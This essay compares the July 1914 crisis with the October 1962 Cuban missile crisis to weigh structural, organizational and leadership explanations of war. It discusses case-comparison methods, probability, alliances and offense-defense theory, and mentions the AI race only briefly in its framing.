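# July 1914 and October 1962 compared: a test of structural explanations of war, and what it implies for the AI race

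## The two crises and three ways of explaining them

The July Crisis was the diplomatic crisis that led from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 to the declarations of war in early August and the First World War. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and reached a settlement. In both crises, great powers with allies to support and ready-made war plans came close to a general war within a few weeks. Scholars compare the two to find out how much the situation states are in, their military organizations and the people who govern them each contribute to war. The answer also bears on the current claim that companies and states competing to develop artificial intelligence cannot escape the pressure to race, because that claim also explains behavior mainly by the situation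 and leaves little to anyone's choice.

### July 1914

In Sarajevo, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife. Sarajevo was the capital of Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. Some of the conspirators had trained in neighbouring Serbia and carried weapons from a Serbian state arsenal. In 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, the historian Annika Mombauer traces the plot to the head of Serbian military intelligence and a secret society of officers, and holds that the Serbian government had not sanctioned it. Vienna had little evidence either way, but the day after the shooting the chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded mobilization against Serbia. Mobilization meant calling up reservists and moving the army to its wartime positions by rail, on fixed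 timetables. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, agreed that the moment was favourable but first wanted to know what Germany would do.

Germany gave its answer on 5 and 6 July. Austria-Hungary's ambassador in Berlin reported, in a telegram reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Blank Check”*, that Kaiser Wilhelm II promised "full support" even if war with Russia followed, and that the Kaiser thought Russia "not at all ready for war". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed the promise, which historians call the blank cheque. Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, regards several assumptions behind it as faulty: that Austria-Hungary would strike at once and present Europe with an accomplished fact, that Russia would not risk a general war, and that the Tsar would not defend a state suspected of harbouring the killers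 of a royal heir. Bethmann Hollweg accepted the risk of a European war, but on 5 July he did not think it probable.

Austria-Hungary delayed acting against Serbia. On 7 July its ministers agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia an ultimatum it would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objected. He dropped his opposition on 14 July, according to *Towards a New Consensus* (Fata 2022), a review of recent scholarship in a student journal. Two practical matters caused further delay. Many soldiers were on harvest leave until 25 July, and the French president was due in St Petersburg from 21 to 23 July. Berchtold wanted him at sea, out of reach of his Russian allies, when the ultimatum arrived.

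Austria-Hungary's envoy in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July. It gave Serbia forty-eight hours to accept some ten demands, one of which would have let Austro-Hungarian officials help suppress subversive movements on Serbian soil. The envoy had instructions to break off relations whatever the reply. The Serbian government accepted almost all the demands on 25 July, but the envoy still left. Even the Kaiser now thought there was no longer any reason for war. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed mediation, but the German government gave it only half-hearted support and the Austro-Hungarian government did not take it up.

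Russia mobilized in stages. On 24 and 25 July its ministers discussed mobilizing four military districts, and early on 26 July they began preliminary measures known as the "period preparatory to war". Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, although, according to WWI Today, its forces could not complete their mobilization before 12 August. Russia responded with a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. On 30 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the Tsar to agree to general mobilization, which extended to the German frontier. That same day Bethmann Hollweg warned Vienna that Germany would not let its ally drag it into a world war while ignoring German advice. Mulligan regards this late change of mind as a failed attempt to amend the "blank cheque", Germany's earlier promise to support Austria-Hungary.

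The remaining steps took five days. On 31 July Germany sent ultimatums to Russia and France. The Deutschlandmuseum's *Germany issues ultimatums to Russia and France* attributes the hurry to the German war plan, which might fail if the army launched it late. On 1 August the Kaiser signed an order making 2 August the first day of mobilization (translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*), and Germany declared war on Russia. The declaration blamed Russian mobilization. The introduction to Virginia Tech's *The German Declaration of War on Russia, August 1/July 19, 1914* points out that these grounds made Germany appear to be the victim of aggression. Germany declared war on France on 3 August. Its plan required an advance through neutral Belgium, which began on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

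### October 1962

In 1961 the United States backed a failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and in 1962 President John F. Kennedy's administration was planning covert operations against Fidel Castro's government. That July the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Castro to place nuclear missiles on the island. The missiles were meant to deter another invasion, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 4 September Kennedy publicly warned against placing offensive weapons in Cuba. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction there.

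Kennedy learned of the photographs on 16 October, which the National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis* counts as the first of the crisis's thirteen days. The missiles would have most of the continental United States within range, as the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* explains, and Soviet officials had repeatedly denied that they were installing any. For six days Kennedy deliberated in secret with a group of advisers that became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. To avoid alerting Moscow, he kept to his public schedule, speaking at campaign rallies and receiving the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision*, Gromyko repeated the denial at that meeting.

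Some advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike on the missiles and then an invasion. Others favoured stern warnings. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October, when he also demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally presupposed a state of war, and the milder word helped win the support of the Organization of American States. The Joint Chiefs raised the alert level of American forces to DEFCON 3.

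Khrushchev replied on 24 October that the blockade was an act of aggression and that Soviet ships would proceed. Some of them turned back that day and the next. The US Navy stopped others, found no offensive weapons aboard and let them through. Work on the missile sites continued, and American forces went to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert. On 26 October Kennedy told his advisers that probably only an attack would remove the missiles, but he insisted on giving diplomacy a little more time.

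Two Soviet letters followed. The first, long and emotional, reached Washington on the evening of 26 October and suggested that the Soviet Union would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The second came on 27 October and added a condition, the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On the same day a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and Kennedy and his advisers prepared for an attack within days. In public, Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second. His brother Robert, the attorney general, then met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in secret and told him that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey, provided that this was not part of any public settlement. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba. The United States lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after the Soviet Union had also agreed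 to withdraw its bombers, and removed the Jupiters in April 1963.

### Who was allied with whom

Two groupings of great powers faced each other in 1914: the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and the Triple Entente of France, Russia and Britain. Serbia belonged to neither, though Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples. The agreements behind the two groupings differed a good deal, despite their similar names.

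| Agreement | Parties | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Alliance, 1879 | Germany, Austria-Hungary | Military help if Russia attacked either of them |
| Triple Alliance, 1882 | Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy | Help for Germany or Italy against an unprovoked French attack; help for any member that two or more great powers attacked |
| Franco-Russian Alliance, 1894 | France, Russia | Help against a German attack, or an attack by a German ally with German support; immediate mobilization if any Triple Alliance power mobilized |
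| Entente Cordiale, 1904 | Britain, France | Settlement of colonial disputes; no duty to fight |
| Anglo-Russian Convention, 1907 | Britain, Russia | Spheres of influence in Asia; no duty to fight |

The texts of these treaties only partly support the popular account that they pulled one country after another into war in 1914. Italy stayed neutral despite its treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary, and Britain entered the war although it had no obligation to fight for France or Russia. The Dual Alliance was defensive, and in the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had insisted that it would apply only if Vienna had cleared its actions with Berlin and the Russian attack was unprovoked. Wilhelm II waived that right of review, so the blank cheque was a decision that the treaty did not require. The most automatic clause was the one on mobilization in the Franco-Russian treaty. As worded,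 it required France and Russia to mobilize their whole armies at the first news of Austro-Hungarian mobilization against Serbia. Russia took several days to do so, and the French government held back its own measures until it had reliable news of German ones.

Kronenbitter (2019), in *Alliance System 1914*, concludes that the danger came less from rigid alliances than from doubt about whether they would hold. Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary in the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, and ministers in Vienna feared that it would do so again. Each government had reason to treat a crisis as a test of its partners, and a government anxious to keep a partner has less room to compromise. Yet the same alliances had helped to calm earlier crises, including that of 1912–13, so on Kronenbitter's evidence they could either calm a crisis or make it worse.

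The alliances were simpler in 1962. The United States led NATO, which included Turkey, where the Jupiter missiles were based. The Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, the alliance of communist states in Eastern Europe. Cuba was not a member, and its claim to Soviet protection rested on the understanding between Khrushchev and Castro. The allies had much at stake, but the American and Soviet governments made the decisions that settled the crisis.

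### Three kinds of explanation

A structural explanation traces an outcome to the situation the actors share: the distribution of power, their alliances, the available weapons and the incentives that follow from these. On this view, other leaders in the same situation would probably have reached the same outcome. A structural explanation of July 1914 would be that rival alliances, the growth of Russian power and armies that expected to gain by moving early would have brought almost any set of governments to war. For October 1962, it would be that nuclear weapons made war so ruinous for both sides that almost any pair of leaders would have drawn back.

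Historians long favored structural explanations of 1914. According to Fata, those writing before the 1960s blamed impersonal forces and also considered the war inadvertent, meaning that no government had wanted or expected it when the crisis began. Fata judges that the documents have discredited inadvertence, and Mombauer's reading of decisions in Vienna and Berlin supports that view. But a structural explanation doesn't require inadvertence. A government may choose to fight now because it expects to be weaker later, which is known as a preventive motive, and its situation may still explain that choice. Evidence that ministers chose war in 1914 therefore counts against inadvertence without refuting every structural explanation.

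In an organizational explanation, war or peace depends on the plans, routines and command habits of armed forces and ministries. On this account, war came in 1914 because general staffs had prepared mobilization plans that were hard to stop or change once begun, and peace held in 1962 because political leaders kept unusually close control over their forces. The Office of the Historian gives the claim about 1962 some support, describing a crisis run from the White House and the Kremlin with relatively little input from the bureaucracies. That description fits the diplomacy better than the military operations. Navies, bomber crews and missile units were active throughout the crisis, and any of them could have started fighting that neither leader had ordered.

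Leadership explanations start from the beliefs, judgment and choices of particular people. On this view, war came in 1914 because a few men in Vienna and Berlin preferred the risk of a European war to a diplomatic success, and others in St Petersburg and Paris chose not to back down. The 1962 crisis did not lead to war because Kennedy put off an attack that many of his advisers wanted and Khrushchev accepted terms that damaged his prestige.

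Few scholars rely on only one of these explanations. *The Outbreak of the First World War*, by the political scientists Levy and Vasquez, treats structure as the source of incentives and constraints, which domestic politics and the perceptions of a handful of decision-makers then turn into policy. The Franco-Russian mobilization clause is hard to assign to a single explanation because it was part of an alliance, two general staffs wrote it, and ministers still had to decide in July 1914 when to act on it.

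### How much a structural claim says

If similar pressures led to war in 1914 but peace in 1962, how much did they determine the outcome? Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things when they say that structure causes war. They may mean that it makes war certain, likely, or only possible.

If structure makes war certain, the pressures are sufficient by themselves, and different leaders or war plans would change only the date or the details. An even stronger version holds that the First World War was over-determined, meaning that several separate sets of causes were each enough to produce it, so removing one would not have prevented it. Levy and Vasquez point out that the alliances and rivalries usually blamed for the war had existed for years, yet the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 all passed without a general war. If those causes were sufficient in 1914,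 they should have been sufficient earlier. A defender can reply that something had changed by 1914, namely that the Russian army had recovered. This is a fair reply, but it explains the war by one change rather than by the whole structure. Even that explanation is not straightforward, because German generals had been urging preventive war for years, at times when German leaders could have been more confident of winning.

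A more modest claim is that structure makes war likely, meaning that most governments under such pressures would end up fighting but some would not. A single crisis can neither establish nor refute this, whether it ends in war or peace. The claim needs an estimate of how likely war is, because "likely" can mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain, and the higher the probability, the less the outcome can depend on leaders and organizations.

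The weakest version of the claim is that structure only makes war possible. Without rival great powers and large armies, there could have been no general war in 1914, but they did not determine the outcome. The historian Holger Herwig, whom Fata quotes, comes close to this position. He holds that the large causes shaped the assumptions of the men of 1914, who then made the decisions. The claim is easy to accept, but it explains little about why one crisis ended in war and another did not.

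Mombauer finds in her 1914-1918-online entry that every great-power government feared a major European war was bound to come soon, and that this fatalism lay behind most of their decisions in July 1914. A minister who believes that war is certain has less reason to make large concessions to delay it, and some reason to fight while the odds are good. Mombauer herself thinks the war was not inevitable. If she is right, leaders' mistaken belief in the strongest structural claim, that war was bound to happen, helped to cause it.

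## What a comparison of two crises can test

Scholars who compare July 1914 with October 1962 hope that the similarities between the crises will help narrow down why they ended differently. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in *A System of Logic* (1843) as the method of difference. It compares a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it does not, and the two must be alike in every circumstance except one. The circumstance that differs is then the cause, or an indispensable part of it. A chemist can meet this condition by preparing two identical flasks and adding a substance to only one.

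Political scientists use a looser version, the most-similar comparison, in which the cases have different outcomes but are otherwise as alike as possible. The researcher sets aside whatever the cases share and looks for the cause among the factors that vary (Levy 2008, *Case Studies*).

### How alike the two crises were

In both the 1914 and 1962 crises, a great power backed a smaller state, and military chiefs pressed for strong measures. According to Meduza's *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), Russia's chief of staff and war minister convinced the Tsar that the empire would be vulnerable without full mobilization. The Joint Chiefs similarly urged Kennedy to attack Cuba.

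| Feature | July 1914 | October 1962 | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs | Triple Alliance and Triple Entente | NATO and the Warsaw Pact | Yes |
| A client to protect | Serbia, backed by Russia | Cuba, backed by the Soviet Union | Yes |
| Detailed war plans | Mobilization by railway timetable | Plans for an air strike and an invasion | Yes |
| Fear of looking weak | Governments feared losing allies or influence if they gave way | Kennedy had publicly warned against offensive weapons in Cuba; Khrushchev's prestige was at stake | Yes |
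| Great powers deciding | Five: Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France, Britain | Two: the United States and the Soviet Union | No |
| Time to deliberate | Forty-eight hours for Serbia to answer; twelve days from the ultimatum to Britain's entry | Six days in secret, then six more until the settlement | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons | None | On both sides | No |
| Attack on the client | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia | The United States blockaded Cuba but did not attack it | No |
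| First steps of the military plans | The German plan led straight into Belgium | The alerts and the blockade sent no troops across a border | No |

Some of these entries are matters of judgment. Austria-Hungary took twenty-five days to move from the assassination to its ultimatum, and the open phase of the crisis was longer in 1914 than in 1962, although writers often contrast the rush of 1914 with Kennedy's unhurried deliberation. The clearer difference is in which governments had time to deliberate. Kennedy could think for six days before the Soviet government knew that he had found the missiles, while Russia, France and Britain had to respond to an ultimatum whose deadline was already approaching.

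The two crises do not qualify as a test by Mill's own standard, and he doubted that any pair of societies could. He imagined two nations that differed only in their tariffs and their wealth, and called the idea that anyone could find them "manifestly absurd". He reasoned that differences in policy have causes. If one nation has a tariff and the other does not, their position, interests or opinions must also differ in some way, and that difference may affect their wealth too.

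The same difficulty affects the comparison of 1914 and 1962. Kennedy's six days of secrecy depended on aerial photography that no government had in July 1914. By 1962 nuclear weapons existed and two powers were far stronger than the rest, so the number of governments deciding and the destructiveness of their weapons had changed together.

A more modest standard suits the comparison better. Understanding Society's *Paired comparisons* (2008) discusses political scientist Sidney Tarrow's comparison of the Italian Communist Party's fortunes in the north and south of Italy. Both regions had the same national political system, which ruled out many possible explanations. On this reading, a paired comparison is a sensible way to reduce the number of variables, but it does not formally prove cause. But Tarrow's two regions were much more alike than the two crises, which were forty-eight years apart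 and had largely different states in the leading roles.

### Too many differences for two cases

The crises differed at least partly in five rows of the table. Any one of those differences, or any combination of them, could account for the different endings. That makes thirty-one possible explanations (2⁵ − 1), and the two outcomes fit all of them equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher would need further crises, for example one with nuclear weapons and five governments deciding, or one without nuclear weapons in which nobody attacked the client.

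Two cases can test a causal explanation only under strict conditions. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four assumptions required to apply Mill's methods to a few cases: causes always produce their effects, there are no measurement errors, each effect has only one cause, and causes do not interact. All four assumptions are doubtful in a comparison of July 1914 and October 1962.

The assumption about measurement is unsafe because, as Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, scholars have challenged the old view that the war of 1914 was inadvertent. A researcher who had classified it as inadvertent might now have to reclassify it, which would change the comparison with 1962.

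Interaction between causes is an even larger problem, because it undermines the rule of setting aside whatever the cases share. Governments feared looking weak in both crises. That fear may have pushed them toward war in 1914 but not been strong enough to do so in 1962, when war could have meant nuclear destruction. If so, it helped cause the First World War, and a researcher would be wrong to discard it as a common factor.

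### What the two outcomes say about probability

The two crises are better suited to testing the claim that structure makes war certain. If the pressures really were the same in both, the peaceful outcome in 1962 is enough to refute it. Levy adds that a few cases can also count strongly against a claim that one thing is "nearly always" followed by another.

If structure makes war 95% likely in each crisis, the probability of war in 1914 and peace in 1962 is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If structure makes war 50% likely in each, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about five times higher. In general, if the chance of war in each crisis is *p*, the probability of war followed by peace is *p*(1 − *p*).

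| Chance of war in each crisis | Probability of war, then peace |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0475 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |

Someone who initially considered only 95% and 50%, and thought them equally plausible, should afterwards give the 95% figure about a 16% chance of being right. The pair is equally strong evidence against a 5% chance of war in each crisis. But it barely distinguishes 50% from 30%, because the observed outcomes have similar probabilities under each, 0.25 and 0.21. Distinguishing those two as well as this pair distinguishes 50% from 95% would take about twenty crises, half of them ending in war.

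Even if the comparison clearly showed that the pressures did not make war nearly certain, it would not show whether they raised the risk of war at all. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, describes a similar dispute about revolutions. Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats help to cause them, and Barbara Geddes collected data that seemed to refute her. Sekhon shows that the data refute the claim that a threat always brings revolution but support the claim that it makes revolution more likely. Testing the second kind of claim requires comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed cause. Both 1914 and 1962 were crises under strong pressure, so they cannot show how often war breaks out when the pressure is weak.

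The calculation also assumes that the chance of war was the same in both crises. If 1962 was structurally safer, the result can reverse. Suppose the chance of war was 95% in 1914 but only 5% in 1962, because nuclear weapons had made war so much more destructive. The probability of war in 1914 and peace in 1962 is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the two outcomes are what we would expect if a strong structural explanation were true. But a defender of that explanation needs grounds for the 5% other than the peaceful ending, because anyone free to lower the figure after learning that a crisis ended peacefully can fit a structural explanation to every crisis.

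The two crises were not independent either, so the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Kennedy had just read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and the Los Angeles Times' *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* (2014) gives this as one reason he was wary of a strike. Allison (2014) goes further in *Just How Likely Is Another World War?*, arguing that Kennedy went against his initial inclination at several points to avoid the mistakes of 1914.

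If the memory of the first crisis lowered the chance of war in the second from 95% to 80%, for instance, the probability of war followed by peace would rise from 0.0475 to 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. That would weaken the case against a strong structural claim about 1914, but it would not clearly favour a structural explanation of 1962. Although any president in 1962 could have known about 1914, they would not all have drawn the same lesson from it.

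### Two famous crises

The arithmetic also treats the two crises as if they had been chosen without regard to how they ended, but scholars study July 1914 because it led to a catastrophe and October 1962 because it nearly did. A researcher who sets out to compare a crisis that led to war with one that didn't will always find one of each, whatever the usual chance of war. If there had been twenty comparable crises, each with a 95% chance of war, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one had ended peacefully, and that one would be the natural choice to compare with 1914.

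The way these two crises were chosen weakens the evidence against "war is very likely" much more than the evidence against "war is certain". A single peaceful ending under the same pressures refutes certainty, regardless of why the researcher chose that case. Estimating a likelihood requires a list of all the crises that meet some definition, including less dramatic ones such as the earlier Balkan crises that ended without a general war. Levy reports that methodologists no longer accept historical importance as a reason for choosing a case, unless the aim is only to explain that case. Survival adds another bias, because a nuclear war in 1962 might have left few scholars to include the crisis in such a list.

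A further problem is that both crises are so famous that theorists have built theories on them. Levy points out that many propositions about how bureaucracies shape foreign policy come from Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis can illustrate those propositions, but it can't serve as an independent test.

Comparing more crises helps, but only to a limited extent. *Introduction*, which opens Vasquez and Owsiak's book *Crises, War, and Diplomacy* (2025), describes a study of fifteen crises between major states since 1815. Seven, including July 1914, led to a war between major states, and eight, including the Cuban missile crisis, did not. The near-even split comes from their choice of cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often such crises end in war. Vasquez and Owsiak say that fifteen cases are too few to confirm a theory, and they treat the patterns they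 find as hypotheses for others to test.

### Evidence from inside each crisis

The outcomes of the two crises, war and peace, provide only two observations, but each crisis contains hundreds of letters, orders, meetings and changes of mind. Process tracing follows these events step by step to see how one led to the next. Levy considers it especially useful for studying decisions by individuals, small groups and organizations, because it can uncover what people perceived and expected. It also helps when there are few cases, since one explanation of a crisis usually has many implications that a researcher can check within that crisis.

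The three kinds of explanation imply different evidence in the records. If structure decided the matter, people with different temperaments and opinions should have reached similar conclusions in the same situation. An organizational explanation fits best where leaders wanted to stop or change course but existing plans or routines prevented them. If leaders mattered most, the records should show well-informed people in the same government disagreeing, and a decision that depended on whose view prevailed.

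The Joint Chiefs' advice in 1962 is evidence of this last kind. They and Kennedy faced the same missiles and had much the same intelligence about them, but they reached different conclusions. We could not learn this from the crisis's peaceful outcome alone. The disagreement is not decisive evidence, because a president is responsible for more than a military chief is, and another president might also have hesitated. In 1914, Russian generals persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilization. This is evidence for an organizational explanation, though the generals were also reacting to a real German threat, which is part of the structure.

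We can weigh such a finding by asking how probable it would be under each explanation. If a record is 80% likely to exist under one explanation and 20% likely under another, finding it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by four. That is nearly as much as war in 1914 and peace in 1962 together favour an explanation that puts the chance of war in each crisis at 50% over one that puts it at 95%. Several such records can together outweigh the two outcomes, as long as they don't all come from a single source.

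The main danger is that researchers find what they are looking for. Levy warns that if they rely on historians who share their theoretical leanings, they may adopt a selection of facts that already favours their explanation. He recommends that researchers set out the rival explanations beforehand, including their own, and state what evidence would lead them to accept or reject each one.

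## Structural theories applied to both crises

Levy's advice to set out the rival explanations beforehand suits structural theories, because they specify which conditions matter before a crisis begins. Some scholars doubt that such theories are possible. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau liked to quote Blaise Pascal's remark that the history of the world would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, and then ask how anyone could make a system out of that. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) opens with this story and then presents the opposing view, of which Waltz was the leading advocate.

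Kenneth Waltz's theory starts from anarchy, the absence of a government above states, and polarity, the number of great powers. A system with two great powers is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar. Anarchy is constant, so in his theory differences between periods must come from polarity. Other theorists also consider whether attack seems easier than defence, which powers expect to decline, and whether the opponents have nuclear weapons.

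### Alliances among several powers

In a multipolar system, allies of roughly equal strength depend on each other. If one of them collapses, the rest may be too weak to resist the opposing bloc. A government therefore can't restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of its war, because both know it can't let the ally be defeated. When one goes to war, the others follow. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) calls this chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together. In Waltz's example from 1914, Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary because that empire's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

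Multipolarity can also produce the opposite behaviour, called buck-passing. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Germany. Polarity alone can't explain why governments rushed to help their allies in 1914 but held back in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder add a second condition, whether leaders believe that attack or defence has the advantage. Leaders who expect quick conquests think they must help an ally at once or lose it, while those who expect a long stalemate think they can wait and let others do the fighting.

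| | Leaders believe attack is stronger | Leaders believe defence is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | Chain-ganging, as in 1914 | Buck-passing, as in 1938–39 |
| Two great powers | Neither | Neither |

For 1914 this theory predicts firm commitments and fast intervention, except by any power that felt safe enough to wait. The evidence from the four powers that Christensen and Snyder examine mostly fits. France had given Russia little support in the Bosnian crisis of 1909, and Russia gave France little support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. After the second crisis, French leaders came to think a war with Germany almost inevitable and feared losing Russia more than being drawn into its quarrels. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that France would fight if Russia did. His war minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia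 was responding too weakly to Austro-Hungarian military measures.

Russia's change of plan is more striking. In 1910 its staff officers were resisting French requests for an early offensive against Germany, and one of them insisted that Russia would have to attack two weeks later than France. Once they expected the war in the west to be decided quickly, they feared that a beaten France would make a separate peace and leave Russia to face Germany alone. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilizing, and lost an army of a hundred thousand men at Tannenberg. Russia could have waited, since Germany was attacking France first, so its haste is good evidence that fear for an ally mattered.

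As the theory predicts, Britain was an exception, because the Channel and its fleet protected it. It sought a compromise until the last moment and at first planned to send only about four divisions to France.

Chain-ganging explains the spread of the war better than its beginning. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the theory's logic is flawed and that the First World War did not break out in this way. Christensen and Snyder answered in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had never tried to explain the war's origins, only why it grew to cover the continent. But a comparison with 1962 has to explain why fighting started at all, and chain-ganging cannot explain why Austria-Hungary wanted to attack Serbia. It also fits the blank cheque poorly, because Germany promised its support before the ministers in Vienna had agreed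 on war, and so encouraged the attack rather than being dragged into it.

### Berlin and Turkey in 1962

Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), less than two years after the missile crisis, that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each superpower supplies most of its own strength, so it can survive the loss of a small ally and need not follow one into war. Each also knows which opponent to watch. Waltz (2000) adds that with more powers, it is harder to judge each state's strength and whether its coalition will hold together.

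The same theory also gives a reason to expect trouble over small allies. Only one superpower can stop the other, so each tends to react strongly to its rival's gains, even in remote places. Christensen and Snyder think this tendency should be weak, because the places in dispute add little to either side's power. They attribute Cold War overreactions to domestic politics and mistaken beliefs. By their reasoning, neither superpower should have risked general war over Cuba or Turkey.

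The diplomacy of 1962 gives their reading some support. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an essay hosted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, finds no evidence that the Soviet Union consulted its other allies about placing the missiles or answering the American challenge. Kennedy informed his allies only shortly before his speech of 22 October. Among the leading figures, only U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, treated Castro as a participant. Inspections on Cuban soil never took place because Cuba never consented to them, but the superpowers settled the crisis anyway.

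Turkey put less pressure on Kennedy than Austria-Hungary had put on Germany. Kennedy agreed to give up the Jupiters within a day of Khrushchev's demand, and the United States could do without them because its security rested on its own bombers and missiles. Germany had no substitute for the Austro-Hungarian army, especially as its war plan left few German troops in the east to face Russia. Still, the Kennedys insisted on secrecy, because an open trade would have suggested that Washington bargained away its allies' defences when it felt threatened. The alliance therefore limited how Kennedy could make the concession but did not prevent it.

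West Berlin is the stronger parallel to 1914. It lay inside East Germany, and Western forces there could not have held out for long against a Soviet attack. In 1961 Khrushchev demanded changes to its status, Kennedy called up 150,000 reservists, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the new border before withdrawing in stages. According to an article in the Alexander Hamilton Society's magazine, neither leader thought Berlin worth a war, though both had publicly committed themselves to defending their positions there. These commitments resemble those of July 1914, when governments feared that one retreat would cast doubt on all their promises.

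In October 1962, however, concern for Berlin gave Kennedy reasons both to act against the missiles and to avoid attacking Cuba. Accepting the missiles might have encouraged Khrushchev to press harder on the city, but attacking Cuba might have led him to seize it in reply. The German government in July 1914, by contrast, saw the danger to its alliance mainly as a reason to support action. The pressure on Kennedy also came more from fear for American credibility than from fear that the United States could not survive losing Berlin.

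This result is more modest than the claim that two powers do not get drawn into wars over others. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a book about Kennedy's adviser Paul Nitze, holds that the superpowers came very close to nuclear war over both Berlin and Cuba. If so, bipolarity loosened the ties between allies but did not make disputes over those allies safe.

### The advantage of moving first

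The belief that attack has the advantage also affects states without allies. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera 1984) argues that this belief was a principal cause of the First World War. When attack is strong, a small change in the balance of forces lets one side take much more territory. Governments then have more reason to expand, to present rivals with faits accomplis and to hide their plans. They also have more reason to move first, and to fight before an unfavourable change in power makes them vulnerable.

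In Van Evera's account, the size of the first-move advantage depends on three things: how far a state can mobilize or attack in secret, how much its head start would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory that change would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no advantage, so a state that gains a day of secret preparation but can't use it to take or hold territory has no reason to hurry.

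The armies of 1914 greatly overestimated what an attacker could capture. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways all helped the defender, yet the French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms favoured the attack. He reasoned that if two thousand attackers faced one thousand defenders and every man fired once a minute, the attackers would fire a thousand more bullets a minute, and if every man fired ten times a minute, they would fire ten thousand more. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and it favours the larger force whether attacking or defending. Foch also ignored that defenders could shoot from trenches at men crossing open ground.

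Jack Snyder, Christensen's co-author, attributes such errors partly to armies that civilians did not control, since military organizations tend to prefer offensive strategies. The armies' most recent European wars had also often been short and decisive. On this account, the real technology of 1914 should have calmed the crisis, but a false belief about it made war more likely. For a minister in July 1914 who had to rely on his generals, that belief was as much a part of his situation as the size of the enemy's army. But better military advice could have changed the belief without changing any alliances or weapons, so this explanation is only partly structural.

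Van Evera's theory predicts haste and secrecy in July 1914. He looks for both in five steps: Russia's preliminary, partial and general mobilizations, the early French measures, and the German attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège at the start of the war. Leaders spoke as if a lead of one to three days mattered. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize because every hour of delay increased Russia's lead. Governments also took some of their early measures in secret.

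Van Evera concedes that direct evidence of motives is scarce. Generals who wanted to mobilize had reason to exaggerate the cost of waiting, so their warnings are better evidence of what ministers heard than of what the generals had calculated. Other conduct fits the theory less well. Austria-Hungary spent weeks preparing its ultimatum and declared war on Serbia long before its army was ready. France delayed some of its military measures until it had reliable news of Germany's. The fear of being late was strongest in the last days of the crisis, after Austria-Hungary and Germany had already accepted the risk of war.

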